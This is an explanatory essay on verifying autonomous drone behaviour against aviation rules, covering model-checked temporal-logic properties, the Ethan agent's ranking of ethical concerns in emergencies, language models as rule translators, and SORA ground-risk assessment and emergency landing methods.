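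The improved agent no longer satisfied the original formula, so the team replaced that formula with three, one for each case, and the agent satisfied all of them. The change is defensible because aviation law lets a pilot break a rule in an emergency. But the designers wrote their own exception into the rule, so the proof shows that the program follows their idea of airmanship, and validation is still needed to judge whether that idea is right.

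They also had to settle the conflict between turning right for traffic and turning left near an aerodrome. In one version, they added a condition to the aerodrome rule so that it applies only when no object is approaching. To test the method, they planted an error that removed the priority the agent gave to avoiding a collision. With this error, the aircraft began turning right to avoid the object and then turned left to navigate, and the model checker found the fault.

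### Proving a distance

Some rules contain numbers. One British low-flying rule forbids flying closer than 500 feet (about 150 metres) to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The team applied the same limit to other aircraft, assuming that anything closer would create a danger of collision.

Their first translation used an alert from the detect-and-avoid sensor, so the number was still hidden inside the sensor. In 2012 Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, put the distance into the model instead. They gave the model checker a simple physical world in which both aircraft had positions, speeds and headings. The property became:

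> □ ¬B separationUnsafe

The program adds the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. In this model, the belief always matches the simulated distance, so the proof concerns separation as well as the Executive.

The intruder flew straight at the unmanned aircraft and took no evasive action. The model checker repeated the encounter for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, roughly a thousand cases, and the property held in all of them. The closest approach was 944 feet at the shortest range and 1,129 feet at the longest.

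With the 20,000-foot sensor, the aircraft came within 820 feet of each other in the detailed flight simulator, 309 feet closer than in the model. The team suspected that the turns were responsible, because the aircraft changed heading instantly in the model but took time to turn in the simulator. They measured the simulator's turn rate, 0.83 degrees per second, and added it to the model. The model's separation fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's, and they ran the proof again successfully. The 500-foot limit seems safe in this encounter, since 635 feet would remain even if the original gap of 309 feet also applied at the shortest sensor range. But the episode shows that a proof can be correct about its model even when the model overstates how well the aircraft performs.

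This method is also less general. When a sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", the model checker can try both values and so cover everything the Executive might do in response, but with explicit positions it covers only the encounters that someone has built. The team built one, in which a single intruder approached head-on with both aircraft at the same constant altitude. They also reduced the Executive to the plans needed for avoidance. Varying the intruder's speed, heading and starting point would cover more encounters, but the runs would take longer. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models, some abstract and some detailed.

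### An error that the simulated flights missed

The last of the twenty-three properties looks like housekeeping. If the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it should eventually delete that belief:

> □ ( B fuel(level) → ◇ ¬B fuel(level) )

If an old fuel reading stays in memory after a new one arrives, the Executive holds two fuel levels, at most one of them correct, and might approve a route based on the wrong one.

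The model checker took 5 minutes and 41 seconds to find a violation of the property. Its trace showed the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport after its mission, still holding a belief that it had 200 litres of fuel. The team worked back through the program and found that the Executive received a fuel reading when planning to taxi out, when planning its approach and when planning to taxi in, but deleted a reading at only two of these points. The missing deletion belonged after the first reading, so they added one instruction to the relevant plan and ran the check again. This time the model checker found no errors. The check took almost two hours because it had to search the whole program instead of stopping at the first violation.

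The simulator flights had not revealed the fault because the team always gave the aircraft enough fuel. The model checker covered a flight that was short of fuel near its end without anyone having to propose it, though the property it checked does not appear in the rules of the air.

### The Part 108 exceptions as a formula

The right-of-way rule in the proposed Part 108 is a useful exercise in translation because of its four exceptions, in which the drone would have to yield. Call them *broadcasting*, *controlled* (Class B or C airspace), *airport* (the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing) and *dense* (a Category 5 area), and let *conflict* mean that the drone and a crewed aircraft are on converging paths. In the style of Webster and colleagues, a programmer might write:

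> □ ( B conflict ∧ (B broadcasting ∨ B controlled ∨ B airport ∨ B dense) → ◇ B givingWay )

If the drone believes that there is a conflict and that any one of the exceptions applies, it will eventually give way.

Now suppose that a light aircraft without a transmitter is descending over farmland towards a small airport. The drone's camera detects it, but the drone receives no signal, and its map shows neither controlled airspace nor a dense population. The drone cannot tell whether the aircraft is about to land or only flying low, so it believes neither that the aircraft is landing nor that it isn't.

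Under this formula the drone may hold its course, because the formula depends on the drone's beliefs and the drone does not believe that an exception applies. The model checker would report no error. But the crewed aircraft really is landing, so the drone is violating its right of way.

The programmer can reverse the burden of proof:

> □ ( B conflict ∧ ¬(B ¬broadcasting ∧ B ¬controlled ∧ B ¬airport ∧ B ¬dense) → ◇ B givingWay )

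The drone now gives way unless it positively believes that all four exceptions are absent. In the example, it turns aside. This translation is safer, but it removes much of the priority the FAA proposed to give drones. Near any small airport, a drone could seldom rule out that a low aircraft was about to land, so it would usually have to give way.

The choice between the two formulas is an ethical one about who should bear the risk when the drone doesn't know something, and the list of exceptions doesn't settle it. The legal rule depends on what the crewed aircraft is doing, but the program can act only on what it has detected. The aerodrome rule of 2011 had the same problem. The team translated "unless told otherwise" as "unless the agent believes it has been told otherwise". An aircraft with a dead radio would lack that belief even if a controller were ordering it to turn right.

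A missing signal is also ambiguous, because the crewed aircraft may have no transmitter or the drone's receiver may have failed. A program that treats silence as proof that nobody is broadcasting will get the second case wrong, and the stricter formula won't detect the error because the drone holds a false belief.

Neither formula helps if the drone never detects the aircraft, because *conflict* is then never among its beliefs and both formulas hold automatically. Under the proposal's limited detection requirement, a drone near a small rural airport could owe a duty to an aircraft it is not required to be able to detect.

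### Words that depend on judgement

Many flight rules use terms that leave the decision to the pilot. The 2011 study calls the rules of the air "neither precise nor unambiguous" and notes that some rely on ideas such as likelihood, expectation and the other pilot's intention. Anyone translating the rules for a machine has to replace each of these ideas with a test the machine can run.

"All possible measures" is the clearest example. Webster and colleagues argue that the Executive satisfies this duty by entering the emergency-avoid phase, because its design gives it no other way to avoid a collision. The premise is true, but the argument makes the duty depend on the program's abilities, so a cruder aircraft with fewer options could comply more easily. A human commander could not use never having learned to descend quickly as an excuse.

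Under another rule, a pilot who cannot contact the destination by radio must not begin a flight there if poor visibility or low cloud is forecast in the weather reports that it is "reasonably practicable" to obtain. The formula omits the quoted phrase, so the Executive acts on whatever weather beliefs it holds and does not have to look for more information.

The weather formula also contains an "always", written as a □ after the arrow, that makes it stricter than the law. If conditions are bad while the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, the formula requires it to stay there at every later moment, even the next morning after the fog has lifted. The written rule forbids only beginning the flight while the forecast is poor. A reader who compared only the English descriptions might easily miss the difference.

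Webster and colleagues were more cautious about a rule that an aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing, and did not translate it. They suggested requiring the agent to act at the next step of the program, or setting a limit in seconds. Either would give the model checker something to test, but someone would have to choose the time limit, and one that suits an empty airfield may not suit a busy one.

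### Newer translations, and language models as translators

The method can express more than the twenty-three properties. Webster and colleagues report that Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, wrote sixty rules of the air in temporal logic in 2012, but did not use them to verify an aircraft. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds the deadlines that the head-on formula lacked. It turns controllers' and pilots' procedures into formulas that software can check during operations. If a controller tells an aircraft to descend, the pilot must read the instruction back within a set time, and the aircraft must begin descending within a set time after the readback. The second formula refers to the aircraft's observed movement, so it can catch a failure that a proof about beliefs would miss, but it does so only after the deadline has passed.

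Research on automated driving offers another improvement. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes translations of German rules on safe distance and overtaking. It also explains that some temporal logics can measure whether a vehicle complies and by what margin. For the 500-foot rule, such a measure would distinguish a separation of 510 feet from one of 929 feet.

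Translating by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using large language models, but the results need careful checking. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) draws on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems and describes two typical errors by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In one, the requirement said that a navigation system would eventually produce one of four outputs, but the model left out "eventually", so its formula required the output immediately. In the other, the model read "unless" as "not", when it meant that something should continue until a condition occurred. Both errors matter for flight rules, which often include delayed duties and exceptions.

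Newer models may well do better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six of them, but on only 15 requirements, too few to establish how often a model would mistranslate rules across a whole rulebook. They also had the models explain each formula in plain language for readers who don't know the logic. This helps only if the explanation matches the formula, and a model that misread a rule could still explain its misreading fluently.

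People make such slips too. The Liverpool technical report prints one version of the taxi rule with a stray "not", so that the aircraft may taxi only if it does not believe it has clearance. This was probably a misprint, since the 2011 conference paper gives the formula correctly. A model checker given the misprinted version would have applied it without flagging the error.

*World2Rules* (2026) learns rules from reports of violations instead of from legal language. It produced 15 rules from 300 reports. One is that there is a risk of collision when an aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing. The rules are easy to read and match recognised kinds of runway incident. But they describe dangerous situations without specifying what a pilot should do, so they could supply the "if" half of a formula like the head-on rule and little of the "then" half.

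A language model can also help when a drone cannot carry out all of its instructions together. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a model translates a user's instructions into temporal logic with time limits. In one simulated flight, the drone could not go round an obstacle and still reach its goal by the deadline. Guided by the model, the repair software extended the deadline by as little as possible and kept the requirement to avoid the obstacle. This worked because the designers had already decided that lateness is better than a collision. If the only routes left had threatened either a person or a building, extending the deadline would not have helped.

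## Ranking ethical concerns and choosing the least bad plan

A program needs a ranking of harms to choose between a route that threatens a person and one that threatens a building. Ethan, the prototype agent language that Dennis and colleagues presented in 2013, gives the aircraft this ranking as a list. In the journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) write that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". This choice is limited because the agent can be wrong about its surroundings and can choose only among the plans it has.

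### When the agent starts to compare harms

In normal flight, an Ethan agent doesn't compare harms, because the team assumes that its ordinary, lawful plans are ethical by default. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik think designers should rely on this kind of implicit ethics where possible, because they can evaluate the system's moral choices while they build it.

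The agent starts the comparison only when none of those plans applies or when it has tried them without success. This trigger is broader than the one implied by *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey that describes Ethan as a system for conflicts between air regulations. None of the team's three test scenarios begins with such a conflict.

When the agent asks the separate planner for new plans, it sends its goal and the relevant concerns, but not their ranking. The team considered sending the whole ranking and letting the planner return only the best plan, but preferred to keep the ranking private. Privacy is a weak reason in civil aviation, where an authority will want to read the ranking. A better reason is that engineers can inspect or change the ranking separately from the planner.

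An earlier design, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military systems, vetoes any action that breaks one of its constraints. A veto is of little use when an aircraft is rolling along a runway without brakes and every route threatens something, because the aircraft will keep moving even if the governor forbids every route. Ethan's concerns are therefore soft constraints, which the agent may violate when no better plan is available.

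Trying the lawful plans first can be risky, because a lawful plan can still be dangerous. If an Ethan agent met the aircraft with the dropped left wing from the 2011 study, it would turn right, wait to see whether the turn had worked, and only then consider going left, unless someone had written extra plans for the case.

### Concerns, contexts and ranks

The team starts with four general concerns: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself and do not damage property. Harming people is the worst, and damaging property is the least bad. A program can't apply these concerns directly, because the same movement can have different effects in different places. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air.

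A context tells the agent what would count as a violation at the moment. In the prototype, each phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing, is one context, and the aircraft is in only one at a time. For each context, the designers write concerns in this form:

> E(c, φ, i)

Here c is the context, φ is a concrete concern, such as not colliding with people, and i is its rank, a whole number starting at 1. The higher the rank, the worse it is to violate the concern. Two concerns may share a rank. The ranked concerns for a context make up its ethical policy.

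The journal version defines a policy without numbers. As Dennis and Fisher restated it in 2024, a policy is a finite set of concerns ranked by how bad it is to violate them, with ties allowed. The set includes a dummy concern that is always satisfied, so that any real violation counts as worse than none.

In this version, a concern means that the agent considers it unethical "to allow or cause" the bad outcome, so the agent does not distinguish between doing harm and letting it happen. An aircraft that keeps rolling straight into another violates the same concern as one that steers into it. Some ethical theories would distinguish the two cases, but treating them alike is reasonable for a machine that always has to do something, even if only to continue.

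The policies for particular contexts don't always agree with the general list. In the general list, damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property, but in the brake-failure and low-fuel scenarios it ranks lowest, below damage to airport hardware or infrastructure. The second order makes more sense when nobody is on board, and it fits Dubot's view of unmanned aircraft as "sacrificable". The difference doesn't affect the results of the scenarios. But the team calls each context's policy a "refinement" of the general one, and a refinement should add detail without reversing the order.

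### How the agent orders the plans

Suppose plan p₁ violates the concerns in set S₁, and plan p₂ violates those in S₂. The 2013 definition gives two conditions, either of which makes p₁ more ethical than p₂. As printed, the first is that S₂ contains a concern that ranks higher than every concern in S₂. This is impossible because a concern cannot outrank itself, so the second "S₂" is evidently a misprint for S₁. With that correction, p₁ is more ethical if the worst violation in p₂ is worse than any in p₁.

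The other condition applies when the plans' worst violations are equally bad. Plan p₁ is then more ethical than p₂ if it has fewer violations at some rank and the two plans match at every higher rank. If neither plan is more ethical under either condition, they are equally ethical.

Both conditions then reduce to a single rule. Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates:

> p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if, for some rank i, nᵢ(p₁) < nᵢ(p₂), and nₖ(p₁) = nₖ(p₂) for every k > i.

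The agent first counts each plan's violations at the highest rank and prefers the plan with fewer. If the plans tie, it moves down one rank and counts again.

Later accounts of the journal version support this correction. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the agent prefers plans that violate lower-priority concerns and, where the priorities are equal, the plan that violates the fewest. Dennis's slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, which cite the journal version, compare two plans by the worst concern that each violates and the other does not. If these are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse.

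However, the rule in the slides differs from the 2013 rule when the worst concerns are equally bad. It compares the total number of violations, while the 2013 rule compares them one rank at a time. Suppose damage to a power station and damage to a waterworks both have rank 4. One landing site would damage the power station (4), the aircraft (1) and a fence (1). Another would damage the waterworks (4) and a parked lorry (3). The 2013 rule selects the first site, because damaging the lorry is worse than damaging the aircraft or the fence. The rule in the slides selects the second, because it has two violations instead of three.

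The two rules can disagree only when different concerns share a rank, which Ethan allows. The slides may be an abbreviation, but a programmer who worked from them could build an aircraft that makes different choices. The 2013 rule is better because it never lets several minor violations outweigh a more serious one.

### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent's plans for take-off depend on a belief that all is well, so they no longer apply. The planner returns three routes:

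| Route | Concerns it may violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Continue straight on | collision with a crewed aircraft (4) |

The worst violations have ranks 2, 3 and 4, so the agent turns left. Turning left violates two concerns and going straight violates only one, but the number of violations matters only when the concerns have equal rank.

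The second scenario is the head-on encounter with an erratic intruder during the "emergency avoid" phase of flight. The agent's only lawful plan is to turn right and wait for a set time. The intruder is still approaching after the wait, so the agent calls the planner.

In this context, breaking the turn-right rule or the 500-foot rule has rank 2. Colliding with objects on the ground has rank 3, and colliding with an aircraft has rank 4. Turning left would break only the turn-right rule (2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (4). An emergency landing carries the same risk (4) and might also involve hitting objects on the ground (3) and breaking the 500-foot rule (2).

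The agent first turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans are equally bad at rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3, where only the landing has a violation. It therefore returns to base, which succeeds.

The agent detects a failed turn only after the waiting time ends. If both aircraft flew at 100 knots and the wait lasted ten seconds, they could come about a kilometre closer during each attempt. Ethan assesses each plan separately, without accounting for how a failed left turn would affect the safety of returning to base afterwards. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists reasoning about sequences of actions as an open question in the field.

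In the third scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

| Landing site | Concerns it may violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | collision with people (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
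| Empty public road | damage to critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

Only the field with people has a violation at rank 5, so it comes last. The other two sites are equal at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a violation at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

A simpler program might add up the ranks and choose the plan with the lowest total. The road would still come first, with 6, followed by the field with people at 7 and the field with power lines at 10. But if a car appeared on the road, the program would land in the field with people rather than the one with power lines. Ethan's ordering prevents this, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh one at a higher rank.

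The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the concerns. Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a version of the scenario with only the four general concerns and an empty field as a fourth option. The empty field violates no concern, so it ranks first. But the power lines and the road now both violate only one concern, damage to property, so the agent has no reason to prefer the road. Such plans are equally ethical under the 2013 definition, which doesn't specify how to choose between them.

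Designers have little guidance on how to divide ethical concerns. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out that Ethan treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are clearly about safety. They acknowledge that researchers do not understand what makes a concern suitable, or whether some concerns should be grouped under others.

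### The reversed ranks

In the 2013 paper, the code for the brake failure reverses the ranks given in the paper's text. In the code, damage to the unmanned aircraft has rank 4, a collision with airport hardware 3, a collision with people 2 and a collision with a crewed aircraft 1.

If a program applied these numbers literally, turning left would have violations at ranks 4 and 3, turning right would have them at ranks 4 and 2, and continuing straight would have them only at rank 1. The agent would therefore roll towards the crewed aircraft. If that route were unavailable, it would turn towards the member of staff to spare the runway lights.

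Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, so the prototype can't have combined the printed numbers with the published ordering. Perhaps whoever prepared the printed code used 1 to mean "first priority". But the code for the intruder scenario in the same paper follows the text and assigns rank 4 to a collision with an aircraft, so no single reading of the numbers gives sensible results for both scenarios.

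In Dennis's slides, the aircraft also turns left in the brake failure. This confirms the intended decision, but the slides don't include the ranks, so we can't tell from them whether the journal version corrected the code.

The newer notation could cause the same confusion. In the policy that Dennis and Fisher restate, the less serious violation goes on the left of the "greater than" sign. They write the four general concerns as f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where f₄ is damage to property and f₁ is harm to people. An engineer who took "greater" to mean "more important" would rank damage to property as worse than harm to people.

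Nallur warns that a typing error could reverse a robot's priorities. An aircraft with reversed ranks would taxi, take off and cruise normally, because it uses the ranks only when it has no ordinary plan left. A simple test would expose the mistake by making the agent choose between hitting a person and hitting a runway light.

### Flight rules as one concern among others

Breaking a rule of the air has rank 2 in both the intruder and low-fuel scenarios. It is less serious than a collision, so the agent may break a rule to prevent one, much as a pilot may in an emergency.

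This gives Ethan the two tests a program needs before it can use emergency authority. An emergency begins when no lawful plan is available or working, and a deviation is required when every other plan is at least as bad. An aviation authority could read and dispute both tests before the aircraft flies.

However, the test for "required" is cruder than the American provision, which also limits how far a pilot may deviate. Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Descending to 450 feet and descending to 50 feet both break the 500-foot rule, so the agent would rate them equally if they had no other effects. A pilot who descended to 50 feet when 450 was enough would struggle to justify it. The designers could add a separate concern for each band of heights, but they would have to do the same for every rule that can be broken to different degrees.

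The policy can also count the same danger twice. The 500-foot rule protects people and property from low-flying aircraft. If a plan breaks the rule and also risks hitting a building, the agent counts one violation for the rule and another for the building. This makes no difference in the low-fuel scenario, because all three landings break the rule. In another case, the extra violation could determine which of two otherwise equal plans the agent chooses.

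A lawyer might object more fundamentally that the law is not just another item on a list. Dennis and Slavkovik trace Ethan's ethics to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that no absolute moral theory is possible and instead proposed a set of "prima facie duties", each of which binds a person unless a weightier one overrides it. On this view, treating obedience to the law as one duty among several is deliberate.

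But Ross left a person to judge which duty is weightier in a particular case, whereas Ethan's designers decide this beforehand for a whole phase of flight. The team acknowledges that the agent chooses its actions, but that its concerns and policy come from outside. The legal objection therefore applies to whoever gives flight rules rank 2, and an authority that disagreed could demand a higher rank for some of those rules.

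### When contexts overlap

An aircraft could be low on fuel and looking for a landing site when an intruder approaches. It would then have to consider the concerns in both the low-fuel and the intruder policies, but nobody has ranked the two sets against each other.

The rank numbers are meaningful only within a single policy. Damage to critical infrastructure has rank 4 in the low-fuel policy, and colliding with an aircraft has rank 4 in the intruder policy, so a programmer who merged the lists would accidentally make them equally bad. The merged list would also make hitting people on the ground (5) worse than hitting an aircraft (4), although the brake-failure policy ranks hitting a crewed aircraft as worse than hitting people.

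Dennis and colleagues recognise this problem. They describe two overlapping contexts that share one concern, where each context also has a concern that the other lacks. The agent can compare each of these unshared concerns with the shared one, but can't compare them with each other. The team says they can still build an ordering of plans, but must extend it to cover missing and conflicting comparisons, which they left to future work.

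Until someone supplies the missing comparisons, the aircraft might face two plans that can't be compared under its policy. The agent could choose at random between equally bad plans, because the designers have accepted either outcome, but if the plans are incomparable, one may be far worse and the agent has no way to tell which. A designer could avoid the problem by ranking all concerns in one list for the whole flight, but the ranks could not then vary by context.

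For contexts that the designers didn't foresee, the team proposes getting the missing information from the surroundings. A computer at an unfamiliar landing site could act as an agent for that context. The aircraft would send it general concerns, such as not harming people, and receive a list of the concrete outcomes that would violate them there. The aircraft would still apply its own ranking. This might work at an equipped airport if both computers used the same definition of "harm", but an aircraft in trouble is likely to come down in a field or on an empty road, where there is no such computer.

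Nallur criticises the method's reliance on foreseen contexts and also objects that it assumes only one plan could apply. The second objection seems mistaken, since Ethan is designed to choose among several plans.

### What the planner has to know

The planners were hard-coded stand-ins, so the scenarios test how the agent chooses between labelled plans, but not whether an aircraft could find those plans or label them correctly.

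The choice can depend on a single label. In the brake-failure scenario there are lights on both sides of the runway, but the planner labels only the left turn as a collision with airport hardware. This omission is harmless as long as the planner also detects the member of staff on the right. If it failed to detect that person, the right turn would violate only the concern about damage to the aircraft (1). It would then rank above the left turn (1 and 2), and the agent would steer towards the person. In that case, labelling the lights on both sides would make the two turns tie.

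The intruder scenario is just as sensitive. The planner labels the left turn only as a breach of the turn-right rule, although an aircraft is still approaching head-on. If the intruder belatedly turned to its own right, the left turn would take both aircraft to the same side. If the planner added the risk of hitting an aircraft (rank 4) to the left turn, that option would have violations at ranks 4 and 2. Returning to base would have violations only at rank 4, so the agent would return to base first.

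The agent also can't choose a plan that nobody proposes. If the aircraft without brakes could shut down its engine and stop before reaching the taxiway, that might be better than any of the three routes. Because that plan isn't on the list, the agent would choose one of the three routes, and its choice would still be the most ethical plan available to it.

The team replied in 2013 that the work was not intended to build a planner, and that researchers had already developed planning systems that could be connected to an agent like Ethan. This explains where the routes might come from better than where the labels might come from, because a route planner can calculate a path to a field without knowing that there are people in it.

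The later papers take the second question more seriously. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that work in machine ethics generally assumes, usually without saying so, that the ethical program has detailed and sometimes subtle information. They call for research on "ethical situation awareness", meaning ways of obtaining that information. Dennis and Fisher found that Ethan and comparable systems either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or had an "oracle" supply the answers in a suitable form.

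Dennis and Fisher propose separate programs, each of which examines the options for one kind of harm and passes its findings to the program that makes the choice. For the aircraft without brakes, one program might look for people and another for damage to property. Engineers could then test how reliably the first program detects people without testing the ranking at the same time. Dennis and Fisher say this arrangement doesn't solve the problems by itself. A program that looks for people must still detect the member of staff in time for the aircraft to turn.

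Even a correct label shows only that a plan might violate a concern. A plan with a remote chance of hitting one person would get the same label as a plan almost certain to hit ten, so Ethan would treat them as equally bad.

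## Weighing how likely and how large each harm is

A program can estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, instead of ranking the harms. It multiplies the two figures, adds up the results for each plan and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Civil authorities already base drone approvals on estimates of ground risk, meaning how likely an aircraft is to harm people on the ground and how many it would harm.

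### The ground-risk calculation

The usual measure of ground risk is the expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour. Jiang, Blom and Rattanagraikanakorn (2024), in *Enhancing safety feedback to the design of small, unmanned aircraft*, give the standard formula. With simpler symbols, it is:

> D = F × P × (1 − S) × A × K

F is the number of crashes per flight hour, and P is the number of people per square metre below the aircraft. S is the chance that a person has shelter, such as a roof. A is the area, in square metres, in which the crashing aircraft could hit someone. K is the chance that an unsheltered person in that area dies.

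Here is an example with invented figures. A drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours (F = 0.0001) and flies over 1,000 people per square kilometre, which is 0.001 per square metre. Each crash strikes 10 square metres. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.000001, so the drone would hit one person per million flight hours if everyone were outdoors. If half the people are under a roof and one hit in five is fatal, the expected number of deaths falls to one per ten million flight hours.

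A and K are hard to estimate because few accidents with small drones have been recorded. Jiang and colleagues compare models for the DJI Phantom III, a camera drone weighing 1.21 kilograms. One model sets the area struck equal to the drone's width times its length, or about 0.06 square metres. Another multiplies the drone's weight by a constant, which gives about 0.24 square metres.

Estimates of the chance of death differ even more. One formula, based on military data about injuries from blast and debris, gives a chance above 99% if this drone hits someone's head at its free-fall speed of 18 metres per second. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022), a case study of central Seoul, used 8–10% for a 1.1-kilogram drone falling from 30 metres. The part of the body hit may explain some of the gap, but an operator who could choose between these figures could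 change the result tenfold.

Researchers have begun to replace such formulas with simulations of a drone hitting a human body, a method borrowed from car-crash research. One simulation underestimated head injury by 11% on average when its developers compared it with cadaver tests. The formulas differ from one another by much more than that.

Complete risk tools can disagree too. *Assessment of Multiple Third-Party Risk Models Incorporating Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) compared three of them under matching mission and failure assumptions, and only two produced statistically equivalent death rates.

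These uncertainties matter less when a program compares two plans for the same aircraft. If the estimate of K is ten times too high, it is too high for both plans, so their ranking stays the same. The error matters much more when an authority compares the result with a fixed limit, or when a program weighs deaths against damage to property.

### How SORA turns estimates into requirements

SORA, the specific operations risk assessment, is a method for showing that a flight in Europe's specific category is safe enough. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it. EASA adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in September 2025, and the official text is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The older SORA 2.0 remains in force, but national authorities can stop accepting it. Traficom, the Finnish authority, requires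 new applications to use version 2.5 from 31 March 2026 (*EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*).

SORA's target for ground risk is fewer than one death per million flight hours. The target is meant to ensure that drones pose no greater risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does. Operators don't usually have to work through the formula. They look up a ground risk class in a table, using the aircraft's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density it will fly over. For smaller aircraft, the classes are:

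| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

From the second row down, each step represents roughly ten times as many people and raises the class by one. Safeguards lower the class on the same tenfold scale, so a safeguard that removes about 90% of the risk usually lowers it by one.

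Suppose a one-metre delivery drone flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk class under SORA is 5. The operator shows that most people will be indoors and that the drone can't break through a roof, which lowers the class by one. A parachute that meets SORA's medium standard lowers it by one more, so the final class is 3.

The operator then combines this class with a separate class for the risk of meeting crewed aircraft to get a SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level) from I to VI. The SAIL represents how much confidence the authority needs that the flight will stay under control. It determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance and training.

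If crewed aircraft are rare in the area, the two safeguards reduce the drone's SAIL from IV to II. At level IV, EASA has to verify the design. At level II, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. A mistake about how many people are indoors could therefore also reduce the scrutiny of the drone's design.

SORA is a risk assessment carried out before take-off. It describes a loss of control as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence", and calls for emergency procedures that either restore control or minimise the hazards until the flight ends. It doesn't specify how the aircraft should compare one hazard with another.

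SORA counts only deaths. It leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, because such damage is hard to quantify and countries differ in how sensitive they are to it. EASA advises operators to do that assessment with the organisations responsible for the infrastructure. A program that chose landing sites by SORA's measure alone would give no weight to damaging a power line.

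### Choosing a landing site from maps and cameras

Once a failure forces an aircraft to come down, the failure rate no longer matters. The other terms of the formula can still be used to compare the sites within reach: how many people are there, whether they have shelter, how large an area the aircraft would strike and how hard it would hit. A camera can show who is at nearby sites now. A population map also covers sites beyond the camera's view, but it may not show who is there today.

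*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) proposes a way to make the map more informative. Software first divides satellite images into candidate areas, and a model that handles both images and text then examines each area together with information about places in it. In one test question, the model had to sort sites including a metro depot, a scenic area and farmland by suitability for landing. In the scenario, it was 9 a.m. on a Thursday and a football match was taking place nearby, which an ordinary population map would not show.

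The framework identified risks more accurately than the comparison methods on test questions its developers wrote. It also produced a written reason for each choice. It has two acknowledged weaknesses, both serious in an emergency. The model runs on remote computers, which takes time, and the satellite images come from outside suppliers and vary in quality. An aircraft that has lost its radio link may be unable to reach the model.

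de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, rely on a downward-facing camera and no map. A neural network labels every pixel of the picture, and the program converts the labels into risk scores, such as 0 for grass, 1 for vegetation and 4 for vehicles and pedestrians. The program remembers the highest score it has given each spot since the emergency began. A road where a car has just passed therefore stays risky after the car has gone.

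The program then widens the dangerous areas to leave a margin and calculates a cost for each point p:

> V(p) = α × risk(p) + β × distance(p)

The weights α and β determine how far the drone will fly to reach a safer spot. The drone flies towards the point with the lowest cost, and descends only while that point stays steady beneath it.

The team tested the method on recorded video of four urban scenes, with an emulated drone whose view moved within the footage. In each scene, they ran 100 trials from random starting positions and compared them with landings at random points. With moving traffic and pedestrians, the method succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the scene, compared with 45% to 66% for random landings. It took about 15 to 17 seconds to land, compared with about 7 seconds for random landings.

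A landing counted as successful if no high-risk object lay within half a metre of the landing point, which is a narrow margin in a crowd. In the hardest scene, the method failed in 10% of trials, and a high-risk object lay within one metre in 20%.

The same neural network also judged the success of most landings, so it could have missed the same pedestrian twice. To check, the team labelled the dangers in one video by hand. The success rate was 98% with either set of labels, which is reassuring for that video. However, the tests used recorded footage, in which people cannot react to a falling drone by running towards it or away from it. The landing method also needs an aircraft that can hover and wait, which a drone with a failed motor may be unable to do. The team plans real flights under controlled conditions.

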